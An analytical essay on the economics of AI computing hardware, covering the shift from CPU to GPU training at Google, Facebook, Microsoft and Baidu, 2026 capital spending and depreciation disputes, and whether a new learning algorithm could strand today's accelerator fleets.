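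The chart is weak evidence. Teams submitted more than three entries each on average, so one team with a GPU could count several times. NVIDIA had also been supplying hardware to entrants for two years, and in 2015 it joined IBM in offering qualifying teams free use of servers with four GPUs each, so the count partly reflected hardware that NVIDIA itself had provided.

The article that carries the chart also wrongly says that Google's 2014 team trained its 22-layer network "within a week using a small number of high-end GPUs". Szegedy and colleagues trained the network on CPUs and only guessed that a few GPUs could do it in a week. If NVIDIA classified the entry the same way in its chart, it counted the contest's most prominent CPU result as a GPU result.

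People could rent GPUs for training before AlexNet. Amazon Web Services (2010) announced its first rented GPU servers on November 15, 2010. Each had two NVIDIA Tesla M2050 cards, and Amazon (2010) advertised them as requiring "no upfront investment or long-term commitment". A customer on those terms has no sunk cost and can switch chips as soon as the software allows. But Amazon introduced no new server aimed at GPU computing until late September 2016, according to TOP500 (2016), a site that tracks supercomputers. Before then, it added only a type meant for graphics. The gap of nearly six years suggests that few customers were asking for a new GPU computing server.

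Google began renting out GPUs on February 21, 2017, when Barrus (2017), in *GPUs are now available for Google Compute Engine and Cloud Machine Learning*, announced a public test in three regions, with up to eight GPUs per machine. Google had described its own training systems with thousands of GPUs 15 months earlier. The three largest cloud companies now all rented out GPUs, but Sverdlik (2017), in *Google Launches Bare-Metal Cloud GPUs for Machine Learning*, observed that relatively few companies beyond a small group of web giants used machine learning in production. The rental dates are little guide to the pace at Google or Facebook, which had their own data centers, but they rule out lack of access as the reason other companies waited.

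### The kind of work

The longest lags are explained by the kind of work being done. Baidu and Facebook offer the fairest comparison available because each trained both image networks and ranking or advertising networks, under the same owner and in much the same data centers. Facebook moved its ranking models to GPUs at least five years after its photo models, and the gap between images and advertising at Baidu was probably about as long.

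The size of the lookup tables was probably the main cause. In Acun and colleagues' 2020 tests at Facebook, GPUs saved energy only on the ranking models whose tables fit in GPU memory.

Even if the tables had been small, the move would have taken longer because advertising requires stricter accuracy and Facebook's GPUs were far from most of its ranking data.

This explanation does not account for why companies doing the same work used different hardware. In 2014 Google and Microsoft each trained a prominent image network on CPUs, while Baidu was building a GPU cluster for the same task.

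### Servers already in place

University groups, which didn't have many CPU servers, moved to GPUs years before any of the four companies. This fits the idea that owning many servers slowed companies down, but the university groups also had smaller networks and less finely tuned CPU code, so their lack of servers doesn't fully explain why they moved first. Among the companies, there is no clear relation between how many CPU servers each owned and how long it took to move. Baidu moved its image and speech work fastest, even though it ran a large search engine.

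The dates when companies switched to accelerators fit their spare server capacity better than their total capacity. Google turned to accelerators when it forecast that voice search would need far more than its spare servers, and Facebook moved its ranking models after their training had outgrown its idle machines. Until then, the spare machines had cost both companies almost nothing to use. Neither company has published how full its servers were, so the only evidence for this link is the timing of these two cases.

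### Software

Large companies took two or three years to move image networks to GPUs, mostly because of old software. The best evidence comes from Cui and colleagues, whose GPUs sat idle most of the time until they replaced a parameter server written for CPUs. A company that had tried GPUs with the older server would have concluded, as Microsoft's team did, that GPUs were a poor way to train large networks on many machines.

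At Google, DistBelief suited the image network that one team trained on CPUs in 2014 but not the translation network that another team trained on GPUs, so the translation team had little reason to stay with DistBelief. The image researchers moved to GPUs by the end of 2015, around the time Google's teams began switching to TensorFlow.

By April 2016, NVIDIA listed Facebook's Torch, Google's TensorFlow, IBM's Watson and Microsoft's CNTK as running on its chips. Its data center sales more than doubled in the fiscal year that had just begun. Ready-made software probably helped, since companies no longer needed people who could write GPU code from scratch. But NVIDIA also released a new generation of chips that year, and the two effects can't be separated.

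### Power, cooling and networks

The physical demands of GPUs did little to slow early adoption, because the first clusters were small. Stanford used 16 servers and Baidu 36, so each could buy a fast network for a single room. Google avoided those demands for inference by designing the TPU to fit into servers it already had.

At Facebook's scale, the same demands became a serious obstacle, and the company had to redesign its data centers during the expansion. It ordered the GPUs in 2022 and was still presenting the new building design in May 2023. The redesign explains a delay of about a year at the end of Facebook's move to GPUs, but not the earlier years.

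### Did earlier spending delay the switch?

Several companies gave up expensive work once something better was available, according to their published accounts. Google dropped DistBelief after more than 50 teams had used it, and Meta cancelled the wide rollout of an inference chip it had designed. No company's published account shows it staying on CPUs because it had already paid for them.

Using up old machines can be sensible, so the test is whether a company kept buying CPUs for work that GPUs did more cheaply. The closest case is Facebook in 2020, which still used CPU clusters to train the two smaller ranking models that Acun and colleagues tested. Multiplying the number of servers in each cluster by the relative speed of the GPU version shows that one GPU server did the work of about 31 CPU servers on each of those models, but only about 11 on the model with the largest tables.

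Facebook was adding training capacity quickly at the time, so at least some of those CPU servers were probably new purchases. At a ratio of 31 to one, GPU servers would very likely have been the better buy for the smaller models, even at their higher price. Facebook may have kept using CPUs partly out of habit, but the week-long search for settings that kept the GPU versions accurate could also have slowed the change. Identical CPU servers were also useful because any service could use them. In 2022 the company's head of infrastructure blamed a gap in tools and processes, which fits the software explanation better than attachment to old servers.

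For a while, CPUs were good enough for image networks. GoogLeNet was trained on them and won the 2014 ImageNet contest. The hardware choice of a company that started in, say, 2014 with a large advertising business and no servers would show what Facebook would have bought without its existing fleet, but no such company has published its choice.

### What each company lost

Google lost software and the time its engineers spent rebuilding networks on TensorFlow.

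Microsoft lost less, because Project Adam ran on 120 ordinary servers that Azure could use for something else. It lost mostly the work of the team that built the system.

Baidu reported no loss from the change. Its image and speech researchers described no established CPU training system that they had to abandon. The K40 cards in Minwa must have become outdated quickly, but replacing them with newer GPUs is a separate expense from moving off CPUs.

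Facebook lost the most from the change by its own accounts. It wrote off at most about $1.1 billion on data center projects because of it, and none of its published write-offs were for CPU servers. No accounts show what it spent on the cancelled chip rollout, or any advertising revenue it lost while it was short of capacity.

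## Today's accelerator fleets beside the CPU fleets of 2012

Google spent about $3.3 billion on property and equipment in 2012, according to its annual report. In the third quarter of 2026, it spent that much about every six days. Microsoft spent about $2.3 billion in its fiscal year to June 2012, or 3 percent of its revenue. In the quarter to September 2026 it spent $39 billion, or 42 percent of its revenue, according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft beats expectations fuelled by Azure cloud business* (2026). Both companies have grown much larger since 2012, but their growth explains only a small part of the increase.

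Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, tracks the capital spending of the four biggest buyers. The table gives his figures in billions of dollars.

| | Plan for 2026, in January | Plan for 2026, in October | Spent July to September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 78.7 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 | 51.4 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (estimate) | 170 | 45.2 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 | 34.9 |
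| Total | 640 or more | 720–740 | 210 |

Microsoft's $45.2 billion is larger than the $39 billion above because it also includes some long leases. The four companies expect to spend more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks they will likely spend a combined trillion dollars.

Much of the money goes to NVIDIA, which reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter ending October 25, 2026, up 110 percent from a year earlier. At that rate, its data center business takes in about as much in three days as it did in the five years to January 2018.

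Single sites now cost more than whole companies used to spend. Meta owns a fifth of data center projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion. NVIDIA has promised $105 billion in credit support for a campus in Ohio that will serve OpenAI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. That is 32 times Google's capital spending in 2012, although the guarantee is the most NVIDIA might have to pay, not the price of the buildings.

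### How much of the fleet does one kind of work

In 2012 neural networks were a tiny part of Google's server workload. The YouTube experiment used 1,000 servers for three days. Even at the $5 million that NVIDIA's Steve Oberlin later estimated, those servers would have cost only 0.15 percent of Google's capital spending that year.

None of the four companies publishes the share of its machines that are accelerators, but NVIDIA's sales allow a rough estimate. Tom's Hardware reports that NVIDIA's quarterly data center revenue from hyperscale customers, the operators of the largest data centers, was $60.1 billion. The four companies spent about $183 billion in nearly the same quarter, excluding the $27.6 billion that Amazon spent outside its cloud business. NVIDIA's hyperscale sales equal about a third of that spending. AI's true share of the spending could be lower, because NVIDIA's hyperscale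 category may include other companies, but it is probably higher, because the estimate excludes Google's TPUs, Amazon's own accelerators, and the buildings and power equipment for all of these chips.

The rest of NVIDIA's data center revenue, $47.5 billion, came from AI cloud providers, industrial companies and other businesses. Some of these buyers are "neoclouds", young companies whose main business is renting out GPUs. They have no search engine or online store of their own to run on idle machines.

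Ordinary computing is still growing. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that customers who spend more on AI also buy more of Amazon's standard computing, storage and networking. NVIDIA, which also sells CPUs, expects its revenue from them to more than double in its next fiscal year. Companies that own both CPU servers and accelerators can still move general work among the CPU servers, as they did in 2012, but those servers are now a smaller part of what they buy.

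### What a GPU can and can't do well

GPUs were already specialized chips in 2012, and they have since become more specialized in one respect. The table compares NVIDIA's ratings for the K20X, its fastest server card of 2012, with those for the H100 of 2022. Speeds are in trillions of operations per second.

| | K20X | H100 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit numbers | 1.3 | 34 | 26 times |
| 32-bit numbers | 3.95 | 67 | 17 times |
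| 16-bit numbers, matrix multiplication only | no faster than 32-bit | about 990 | 250 times |
| 8-bit numbers, matrix multiplication only | no faster than 32-bit | about 1,980 | 500 times |
| Memory speed | 250 GB/s | 3,350 GB/s | 13 times |

The large gains come from separate circuits that NVIDIA calls tensor cores, which it first added in 2017. A tensor core only multiplies small dense matrices and adds up the results. It works on low-precision numbers, which rules out many scientific calculations. Programs that can't use tensor cores run on the chip's ordinary cores, whose 32-bit speed is 7 percent of the tensor cores' 16-bit speed.

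That 7 percent is still 17 times the speed of a K20X, or about six times as fast per watt, since the H100 draws three times the power. The balance between arithmetic and memory in the ordinary cores has also stayed about the same. The K20X could do 16 operations on 32-bit numbers for each byte it read from memory, and the H100's ordinary cores can do 20. Its tensor cores must do about 300 per byte to run at full speed. The newer chip is therefore better at every kind of numerical work, but most of its advantage, and presumably most of its price, depends on dense matrix multiplication.

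The H100 has a feature that NVIDIA calls the Transformer Engine, after the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models. It tracks the range of the numbers in each layer and picks 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic accordingly. Other dense networks can use it too. NVIDIA also advertises twice the 16-bit and 8-bit speeds in the table for networks in which two of every four neighboring weights are zero. Networks with zeros in irregular places don't get this speedup, so the problem that Szegedy's team described in 2014 remains.

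Databases, web servers and other programs with many conditional branches still belong on CPUs, as do calculations in which each step depends on the one before.

GPUs have become more general because they can handle more data. The H100 has 80 GB of memory, compared with 6 GB on the K20X, and fast links let many cards work on one neural network. The added capacity helped Facebook move its largest ranking models off CPUs. A GPU can now switch between language models, image networks and advertising. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has made such flexibility a goal, saying in late 2025 that a "fungible" fleet, whose machines can switch between jobs, was key to competing in AI, according to CRN's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*.

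Google's TPUs suit a narrower range of work than GPUs. Versions after the first can train neural networks as well as run them, but like the H100's tensor cores, they reach full speed only on large dense matrix multiplications. Google now sells TPU systems to other companies, but those buyers presumably want them for neural networks too.

Scientific computing, the main other use for such chips, is far too small a market to absorb today's fleet. In the year to January 2014, before most companies had started buying GPUs for deep learning, NVIDIA's data center revenue was nearly $200 million, much of it from scientific computing. NVIDIA now takes in that much in about four hours. Scientific demand has surely grown since, and lower prices would raise it further, but it would have to grow several hundredfold to absorb a meaningful share of the fleet.

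### Who pays for the machines

In 2012, Google could easily pay for its servers, because its business brought in about five times as much cash as it spent on property and equipment. In the third quarter of 2026, its free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital spending, was negative $9.1 billion, partly because of a European fine and the stock it bought to supply its TPU customers. Amazon and Meta also had negative free cash flow that quarter. Over the year to September, the four companies together had $62.4 billion in free cash flow, 70 percent less than in the year before, according to Fitzgerald.

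They are borrowing to make up the difference. Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta, Microsoft and Oracle sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*, from the Italian outlet LaC News24. *Big tech's $750 billion AI bet faces strain with slowing core growth* (Love and Soper, 2026) reports that the companies have also sold shares and taken on trillions of dollars in future obligations.

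Google's commitments are the clearest example. At the end of September 2026, it had agreed to $924 billion of future purchases, including equipment, computing capacity and energy, plus $152 billion in other obligations, including leases that had not yet begun. The purchases alone equal more than four and a half years of spending at the 2026 rate. Unlike the sunk costs of 2012, this money hasn't been spent yet, but a later decision can't avoid the cost unless Google can cancel the contracts or resell what it buys. In 2012 Google's researchers could try a new kind of chip without worrying about commitments of this size to buy servers in later years.

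Other companies bear part of the risk. Meta will invest about $8 billion, a fifth of the cost of its Louisiana and Texas projects, and outside investors will provide the rest. Meta will then rent the buildings from 2028 and 2029. Microsoft's leases can last up to 20 years, according to Amy Hood, its chief financial officer. A building with a 20-year lease will need three or four generations of chips if each lasts five or six years, so its owner depends on later chips fitting the building's power supply and cooling. Data center designs can go out of date quickly. In 2022, Meta stopped work on data centers that didn't suit GPUs.

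Microsoft limits its risk on the chips. Hood told investors in late 2025 that the company bought GPUs, CPUs and other short-lived equipment to match the length of its customers' contracts. If a contract covers most of a chip's useful life, the customer bears most of the risk that the chip becomes outdated, as long as the customer can pay.

NVIDIA has also taken on financial risk from its customers. Tom's Hardware reports that it could owe up to $118 billion under guarantees, most of it for the Ohio campus, which OpenAI will occupy under 20-year leases. NVIDIA has also committed to buy $390 billion of components and manufacturing capacity, up from $119 billion two quarters earlier. If demand for AI computing fell sharply, NVIDIA would lose sales while still having to pay for parts it didn't need and perhaps for its customers' rent. As far as the published record shows, no supplier of Google's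 CPU fleet carried a comparable risk.

### How long the machines are supposed to last

Companies spread the cost of a server over its expected useful life. Google said that about 65 percent of its investment in technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 went to servers and networking equipment, which it generally expects to use for six years. That share is at most $33 billion. Spread over six years, it adds about $5.6 billion a year to Google's expenses. Spread over three years, it would add $11.1 billion a year, and Google would report lower profits for the first three years and higher profits after that.

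The large companies once assumed that servers last three or four years and now mostly assume five or six. *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026) describes how they extended these periods, mostly more than once. Their assumptions have since diverged. In early 2025 Amazon cut the life of some of its equipment from six years to five, citing the faster pace of AI technology, and took about $920 million in charges on equipment it retired early. In the same earnings season, Meta lengthened the life of most of its servers and network equipment to five and a half years.

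Meta had good reason to extend the lives of its CPU servers, since newer CPUs offered only small gains. That reasoning applies less clearly to accelerators. In the 16-bit arithmetic used to train networks, the H100 was 250 times as fast as the card NVIDIA sold ten years earlier, a doubling about every 15 months. With gains that large, an old chip costs more to run than a new one for the same work, even if the old one never breaks.

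From July 2026 Microsoft also spreads the cost of its data centers and offices over 25 years instead of 15, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs*. The change affects how it counts leases. Under US accounting rules, a lease that covers most of a building's life, often taken to mean three quarters, counts much like a purchase. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60 percent of a 25-year one, so some future leases may drop out of Microsoft's capital spending even though it owes the same rent.

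### The dispute over depreciation

In late 2025 Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against US mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, accused the large companies of overstating their profits. He argued that NVIDIA's chips may be obsolete after two or three years, but their owners write them off over five or six, and called this "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". The usual estimate is $176 billion of understated depreciation from 2026 to 2028. Cooper attributes that figure to Burry, while Financial Express' *Michael Burry’s AI warning* credits the analyst Aakash Gupta.

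Burry's estimate, about $59 billion a year, is large but not implausible. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together recorded $44.5 billion of depreciation in the second quarter of 2026, or $178 billion at an annual rate, according to figures from the investment bank Jefferies in Business Today's *AI boom's hidden bill*. Burry's correction would add roughly a third to that, though his estimate may cover more companies than these four. Their depreciation will rise steeply whether or not Burry is right, because it was about a quarter of what they spent in those three months.

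Cooper doubts that the companies are misreporting. A useful life is the time a particular company expects to use a machine, so Amazon and Meta can reasonably set different lives for similar equipment. A company that plans to sell its chips after three years would deduct the expected resale price before spreading the cost, which reduces the difference in annual depreciation between a short and a long life. A company that sets the life too long also has to report either higher depreciation later or a loss on machines it retires early, as Amazon did.

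He is more worried about the accounting rules. International standards require a company to depreciate each major part of an asset separately, while US rules don't. Suppose a system costs $100 million, half for chips that last three years and half for power and cooling equipment that lasts nine. Depreciating the whole system over six years costs $16.7 million a year. Depreciating the parts separately costs $22.2 million a year for the first three years. A company can therefore report low early expenses without being dishonest about how long its equipment will last.

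In a September 2026 slide for investors, NVIDIA showed that its A100, H100 and B200 chips keep more of their value than a five-year accelerated depreciation schedule implies. Jensen Huang, its chief executive until November (the Jen-Hsun Huang of the 2014 keynote), also described the company's equipment as a durable asset that is easy to rent out, according to *Инвестор, предсказавший кризис 2008 года, сравнил ажиотаж вокруг Nvidia с «компьютерным пузырём»* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT.

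Burry replied that the slide did not show resale prices. According to Asianet Newsable's *Michael Burry Warns Nvidia, AI Infrastructure Expansion Mirroring 1960s Computer Leasing Bubble*, he said the values came from a model by the analytics firm Silicon Data, which adds up the rent a chip might earn over eight years and discounts the later years. If that is right, NVIDIA assumed much of what it wanted to prove, because the model's result depends on the chip staying in demand for eight years.

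Both sides accept that rents for older chips have held up or risen. Burry attributes this to shortages of memory and electricity, which stop companies from installing enough new chips to replace the old ones. He expects rents to fall once the shortages ease and NVIDIA's newest generation, Vera Rubin, becomes widely available. The A100 is the best evidence against his claim that chips stay useful for two or three years, since customers still rent it six years after its 2020 release. But demand for AI computing has been exceptionally strong for most of that time, so the A100's record doesn't show how long a chip stays useful in an ordinary market.

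Burry compares this to the computer leasing business of the late 1960s. Leasing companies bought IBM's computers and rented them out for less than IBM charged. They could report a profit at those rents partly because they spread the cost over eight years, while IBM used four. For a $1 million computer, that meant expenses of $125,000 a year instead of $250,000. The machines kept working for years, but their rents collapsed when IBM introduced its next generation, the System/370. By 1970 the leasing companies' shares had fallen by about 80 percent.

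Jim Chanos, another investor who bets on falling share prices, asked why NVIDIA doesn't rent out its own GPUs if they are such good assets. NVIDIA has moved partway in that direction. By October 2026 it had $32 billion in agreements with neoclouds that give it a share of their rental income above a guaranteed minimum, which at least suggests it expects rents to hold up.

Nadella's answer, at a conference in November 2026, was that better software keeps old hardware productive for longer. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, accepts that old chips can stay useful but argues that this doesn't prove the accounting is right or that the chips earn more than they cost. Used-chip prices are a helpful check, but the market is small, and Meta's advertising chips may be worth much more to Meta than to anyone else. A chip can also lose most of its resale price without a loss appearing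 in its owner's accounts. Under US rules, a company has to write down equipment only when the total cash it expects from using and selling it, with no discount for later years, falls below its book value, and the test usually covers a whole group of machines.

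## What the precedent implies for a future change of algorithm

Between 2012 and 2022 the large companies replaced their chips but kept their learning algorithm. The networks Google trained on CPUs and those Meta trained on GPUs ten years later all learned by gradient descent. Owners of today's accelerators face the opposite risk, that researchers will find a better algorithm that doesn't suit their chips. Whether the chips suit a new algorithm depends largely on the kind of arithmetic it needs.

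### Three kinds of change

If a new algorithm still consists mainly of dense matrix multiplication, the existing fleet would keep working, as it has through several changes of network design. GPUs trained convolutional networks first, then recurrent ones, and now mostly transformers. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) proposes another design, called SEAD, in which each position takes information only from its neighbors. A standard transformer compares every item in a text with every other, so ten times as much text takes a hundred times as many comparisons, whereas SEAD's work would grow only tenfold. During training, SEAD is an ordinary convolutional network, which GPUs run well.

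An algorithm like this leaves every chip usable but reduces the number each job needs. Companies have often used such savings to run bigger jobs, as Baidu did when it trained on larger images with its faster cluster. The chips would lose value only if their owners ran out of bigger jobs.

Other algorithms would run on accelerators but waste most of what the owners paid for. A program that can't use an H100's tensor cores gets at most 7 percent of the chip's best speed. If it also does only one operation for each byte it reads, the memory limits it to a third of one percent of that speed. The H100 might still beat any CPU at that job, because its memory is much faster, so its owner would go on using it. The owner would lose out later, when someone sold a chip with the same memory but without the idle circuits for much less.

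An algorithm could also run better on a different machine. If that machine is the CPU, companies could switch quickly, because they all own CPU servers and can order more. If it is a new kind of chip, they would have to wait for its development. Candidates include neuromorphic chips, whose units work only when a signal reaches them, and chips that do arithmetic inside the memory instead of moving numbers back and forth. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) estimates that developing a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years. For hardware based on new materials, she expects 10 to 20 years.

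### Game playing on 16 CPU cores

Even after AlexNet, CPUs have beaten GPUs at training neural networks, at least for a while. One case comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error instead of from labeled examples. The program, called an agent, plays a game and adjusts its network to make moves that led to more points more likely. Successive frames of a game look alike, and training on them in order makes learning unstable. The usual remedy was to store past frames and train on random batches of them. Google DeepMind's DQN did this on a GPU.

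*Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia et al., 2016) replaced the store with parallel play. Sixteen agents ran on a 16-core CPU, each with its own copy of the game. Each agent calculated a gradient after at most five moves and applied it to a shared network without waiting for the others, much as DistBelief's copies did through the parameter server. The agents were in different parts of the game at any moment, so their updates varied enough to keep learning stable. The best version was called A3C.

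The table gives average and median scores on 57 Atari games, where 100 percent matches a human player.

| Method | Training | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 8 days, GPU | 121.9% | 47.5% |
| Prioritized DQN | 8 days, GPU | 463.6% | 127.6% |
| A3C | 1 day, CPU | 344.1% | 68.2% |
| A3C | 4 days, CPU | 496.8% | 116.6% |
| A3C with an LSTM | 4 days, CPU | 623.0% | 112.6% |

A3C had the highest average score after half the training time of the GPU methods. But a few games with very high scores can raise an average a lot, and the best GPU method still had a higher median. The GPU methods also used a different learning rule, so the table compares whole systems rather than just the hardware.

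Researchers at NVIDIA soon built a GPU version of A3C. *Reinforcement Learning through Asynchronous Advantage Actor-Critic on a GPU* (Babaeizadeh, Frosio and colleagues, 2016) explains why the chip had done badly. The network was small, and each agent had to run it before every move and train on a few moves at a time. A GPU sits idle most of the time with such small batches, so a straightforward GPU version was no faster than the CPU version.

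"Reinforcement Learning through Asynchronous Advantage Actor-Critic on a GPU" describes a system that left the agents on the CPU, put a single copy of the network on the GPU, and queued the agents' requests so that the GPU could answer many at once. It processed training data up to about 6 times as fast as the team's own CPU version on small networks and about 45 times as fast on larger ones. Because of the queue, the network could change between an agent's move and the update based on it, and the team had to alter the training formula to keep training from failing. The paper appeared nine months after "Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning", which had reported faster training on a CPU than on a GPU. The CPU's advantage came from small batches, and new software was enough to remove it.

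### Skipping most of a layer

The other case relied on an algorithm that avoids dense multiplication. *SLIDE* (Chen, Medini and colleagues, 2019) trained a network to recommend related products from a list of 670,091. The network had one hidden layer of 128 units and one output for each product, so the last layer had about 86 million weights and accounted for more than 99 percent of the computation. Ordinary training multiplies by all of those weights for every example, although only a few of the outputs matter.

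SLIDE finds the outputs that matter with hashing. A hash function turns a list of numbers into a short code, and the functions that SLIDE uses tend to give similar lists the same code. The program hashes each output unit's weights and files the unit in 50 tables, using eight codes for each table. For every example, it hashes the 128 numbers that arrive from the hidden layer and looks up the units with matching codes. If p is the chance that one code matches, the chance that a unit turns up in at least one table is

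1 − (1 − p⁸)⁵⁰

The chance that the tables return a unit is almost 100 percent for p = 0.9, about 18 percent for p = 0.5, and 0.3 percent for p = 0.3. The tables therefore mostly return units that will have large outputs, and the program never calculates the outputs of the others.

On the product data, SLIDE used about 3,000 of the 670,091 outputs per example, which cuts the multiplications in the last layer by a factor of more than 200. It updates only the weights it used. Because the weights change, it also rehashes the units, after 50 steps at first and then less and less often. Each processor core handles a different example and updates the shared weights without waiting for the other cores. The cores rarely interfere with one another because each example uses so few weights.

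On two 22-core Xeons, SLIDE reached any given accuracy 2.7 times as fast as Google's TensorFlow did on an NVIDIA V100. After further tuning, it was about 3.5 times as fast. On a smaller data set of web bookmarks, the untuned version was 1.8 times as fast. SLIDE was also more than ten times as fast as TensorFlow on the same CPUs, so most of its advantage came from the algorithm.

The test favored SLIDE. The network did nearly all its work in one enormous output layer, which few networks do. Its inputs were almost entirely zeros, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge reduces a GPU's usual lead. Three of the six authors worked for Intel, which made the CPUs.

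The GPU program was probably slow as well. The last layer needs about 515 million operations per example for the forward and backward passes, or 250 trillion for one pass through the 490,449 training examples. At its peak speed of about 15 trillion operations per second, a V100 could have made about 1,200 passes through the data in the 5.5 hours that TensorFlow took, and hardly any network needs that many. Many early claims for GPUs relied on comparisons with poorly tuned CPU code, but here the GPU program may have been the poorly tuned one.

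*Accelerating SLIDE Deep Learning on Modern CPUs* (2021) reports that SLIDE's CPU program could also be made two to seven times faster on the same machines by using vector instructions, lower-precision numbers and better memory handling. Even so, Facebook was moving its recommendation models from CPUs to GPUs in those years, although each example used only a tiny part of their parameters. SLIDE is good evidence that sparse algorithms can favor CPUs, but it didn't change what the large companies bought.

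Chen and colleagues concluded that a specialized chip is designed for a particular algorithm, so it can become less effective when a different algorithm proves better. They thought the investment in deep learning chips was reasonable only because researchers had gone years without finding a serious alternative to matrix multiplication.

### Does the hardware choose the algorithm?

Hooker gives a possible reason why no alternative has appeared. She uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Ideas that don't suit the hardware look like failures, so researchers drop them.

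"The Hardware Lottery" uses deep learning as its main example. Researchers had the basic training method and convolutional networks by 1989, but the field did not see deep networks as promising until decades later. In the 1980s and 1990s, several groups built parallel computers for AI. Most of those machines suited programs based on logical rules, and the chips designed for neural networks had too few buyers to pay for new versions. The GPU succeeded because video game players had already paid for its development.

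Hooker thinks specialized chips make the problem worse. She cites a 2019 paper by Barham and Isard about capsule networks, an image-recognition design meant to handle rotated objects better than convolutional networks. The unusual operations in capsule networks run reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs. Chip designers have little reason to fix this. A chip pays for itself only if people use it for more than three years, so they optimize for networks that already earn money.

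More recent papers extend the argument to transformers. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which people test a network more, build better tools for it and invest more in it because it trains efficiently on GPUs, until its dominance looks like a scientific result. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) calls the effect double-edged, since concentrating on ideas that suit existing chips also speeds up progress on those ideas. According to *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026), the same lock-in now affects programming, because a company's existing code, skills and tools influence which kinds of AI-written software it can use successfully.

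If this argument is right, the installed fleet discourages research that would make it obsolete, which partly protects its value. The SEAD paper illustrates this pressure by presenting it as an advantage that the design gives up none of the speed of GPUs.

The evidence for the hardware lottery is weaker than its popularity suggests. Hooker writes that networks with many layers couldn't be trained on CPUs, but Google trained the 22-layer GoogLeNet on them in 2014. She also writes that the Stanford group repeated Google's cat experiment with two CPU cores and four GPUs, but it used 12 GPUs across three servers. These errors exaggerate the limits of the older hardware, which made training deep networks much harder but not impossible. She concedes that nobody can observe how a neglected idea would have done on other chips, and *The Giant Hippocampus* similarly notes that the dominance of GPUs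 doesn't prove the alternatives were better.

Researchers can also influence the hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) advises them to write algorithms for chips that don't exist yet, which gives manufacturers a market to design for. Hooker expected the next few generations of chips to handle networks with many zero weights better, and NVIDIA's H100 does so for one regular pattern of zeros.

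A large fleet also doesn't prevent small experiments. Mnih's team needed one 16-core machine, and Chen's team needed one server. The hardware lottery is more likely to delay an idea at the next stage, when its supporters need thousands of chips to show that it works on large problems.

### One gaming card for a human-level system

Hooker points to the brain as evidence that other algorithms exist, since it learns from far fewer labeled examples than a neural network and uses about as much power as an electric shaver. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, expects a brain-like algorithm to replace today's language models and to need very little computing power.

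*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) starts from an estimate that 10 trillion to 100 trillion signals pass between brain cells each second. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly a system that can do any intellectual work a person can.) If a chip needed one operation per signal, it would have to perform up to 100 trillion operations per second. NVIDIA's RTX 4090, a gaming card, performs 83 trillion.

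Byrnes thinks the true requirement is lower, perhaps by a factor of 100, because a chip wouldn't have to imitate brain cells. He compares this to a laptop, which can multiply two numbers directly far faster than it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication. In January 2023 he gave a 75 percent chance that one gaming PC with an RTX 4090 would be enough to run a human-level system at human speed, once engineers had spent a few years making the algorithm efficient. The median estimate of 108 forecasters on the website Metaculus was that such a system would need about 3,600 times the speed of that card. By 2025 Byrnes expected that such a card could also train the system from scratch.

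A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* objected that the brain's operations are highly sparse, and that GPUs run such calculations very differently from brains. Roughly, if every signal required the chip to fetch one byte from a scattered place in memory, 100 trillion signals per second would need 100 trillion bytes per second. An H100 reads at most 3.35 trillion, so this would take about 30 of them. Dividing by Byrnes's factor of 100 reduces that to a third of one H100. His conclusion therefore depends heavily on that factor, and he says he gives no justification for it.

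A teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours, while self-driving systems train on billions of miles. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* disputes that such comparisons show a better algorithm is waiting to be found. Byrnes agreed that the comparison was unfair, because the teenager already has years of experience of the world, and said he had meant only that AGI didn't exist yet. The brain proves that some efficient learning method is possible, but it is little help in predicting when anyone will find it or whether it will run well on a GPU.

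Today's chips might become more valuable if Byrnes's forecast is right. He notes that companies could run a new algorithm almost at once on existing chips, and if one GPU could do a skilled person's work, its owner would be unlikely to leave it idle. The expensive networks that join thousands of GPUs into one training machine would be more likely to lose value, since a company that can train on a few GPUs doesn't need them. Byrnes also thinks a startup or university group might well find the algorithm first, in which case large companies could lose their lead.

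### Reusing the fleet

Companies already move aging chips to easier work. Experts told CNN (*The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout*, 2025) that a chip can train large language models for 18 months to three years and then do less demanding work for several more. A new algorithm wouldn't end that work immediately, because people would go on using programs based on old models. Similarly, companies kept running networks on CPUs for years after they began training on GPUs.

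Wear limits this. According to CNN, David Bader, a professor of data science, estimates that about 9 percent of GPUs fail in a year, compared with 5 percent of CPUs. If the GPU rate stayed constant, 17 percent of a fleet would have failed after two years and 43 percent after six, though repairs would save some of them.

Scientists could take over some of the chips. *Ride the Wave* urges scientific computing to use the infrastructure that AI companies are paying for, while also investing in new foundations. It identifies energy and data movement, rather than peak arithmetic speed, as the main limits, so a chip with idle tensor cores could still be useful for science. But science is far too small a customer to take more than a tiny fraction of the chips.

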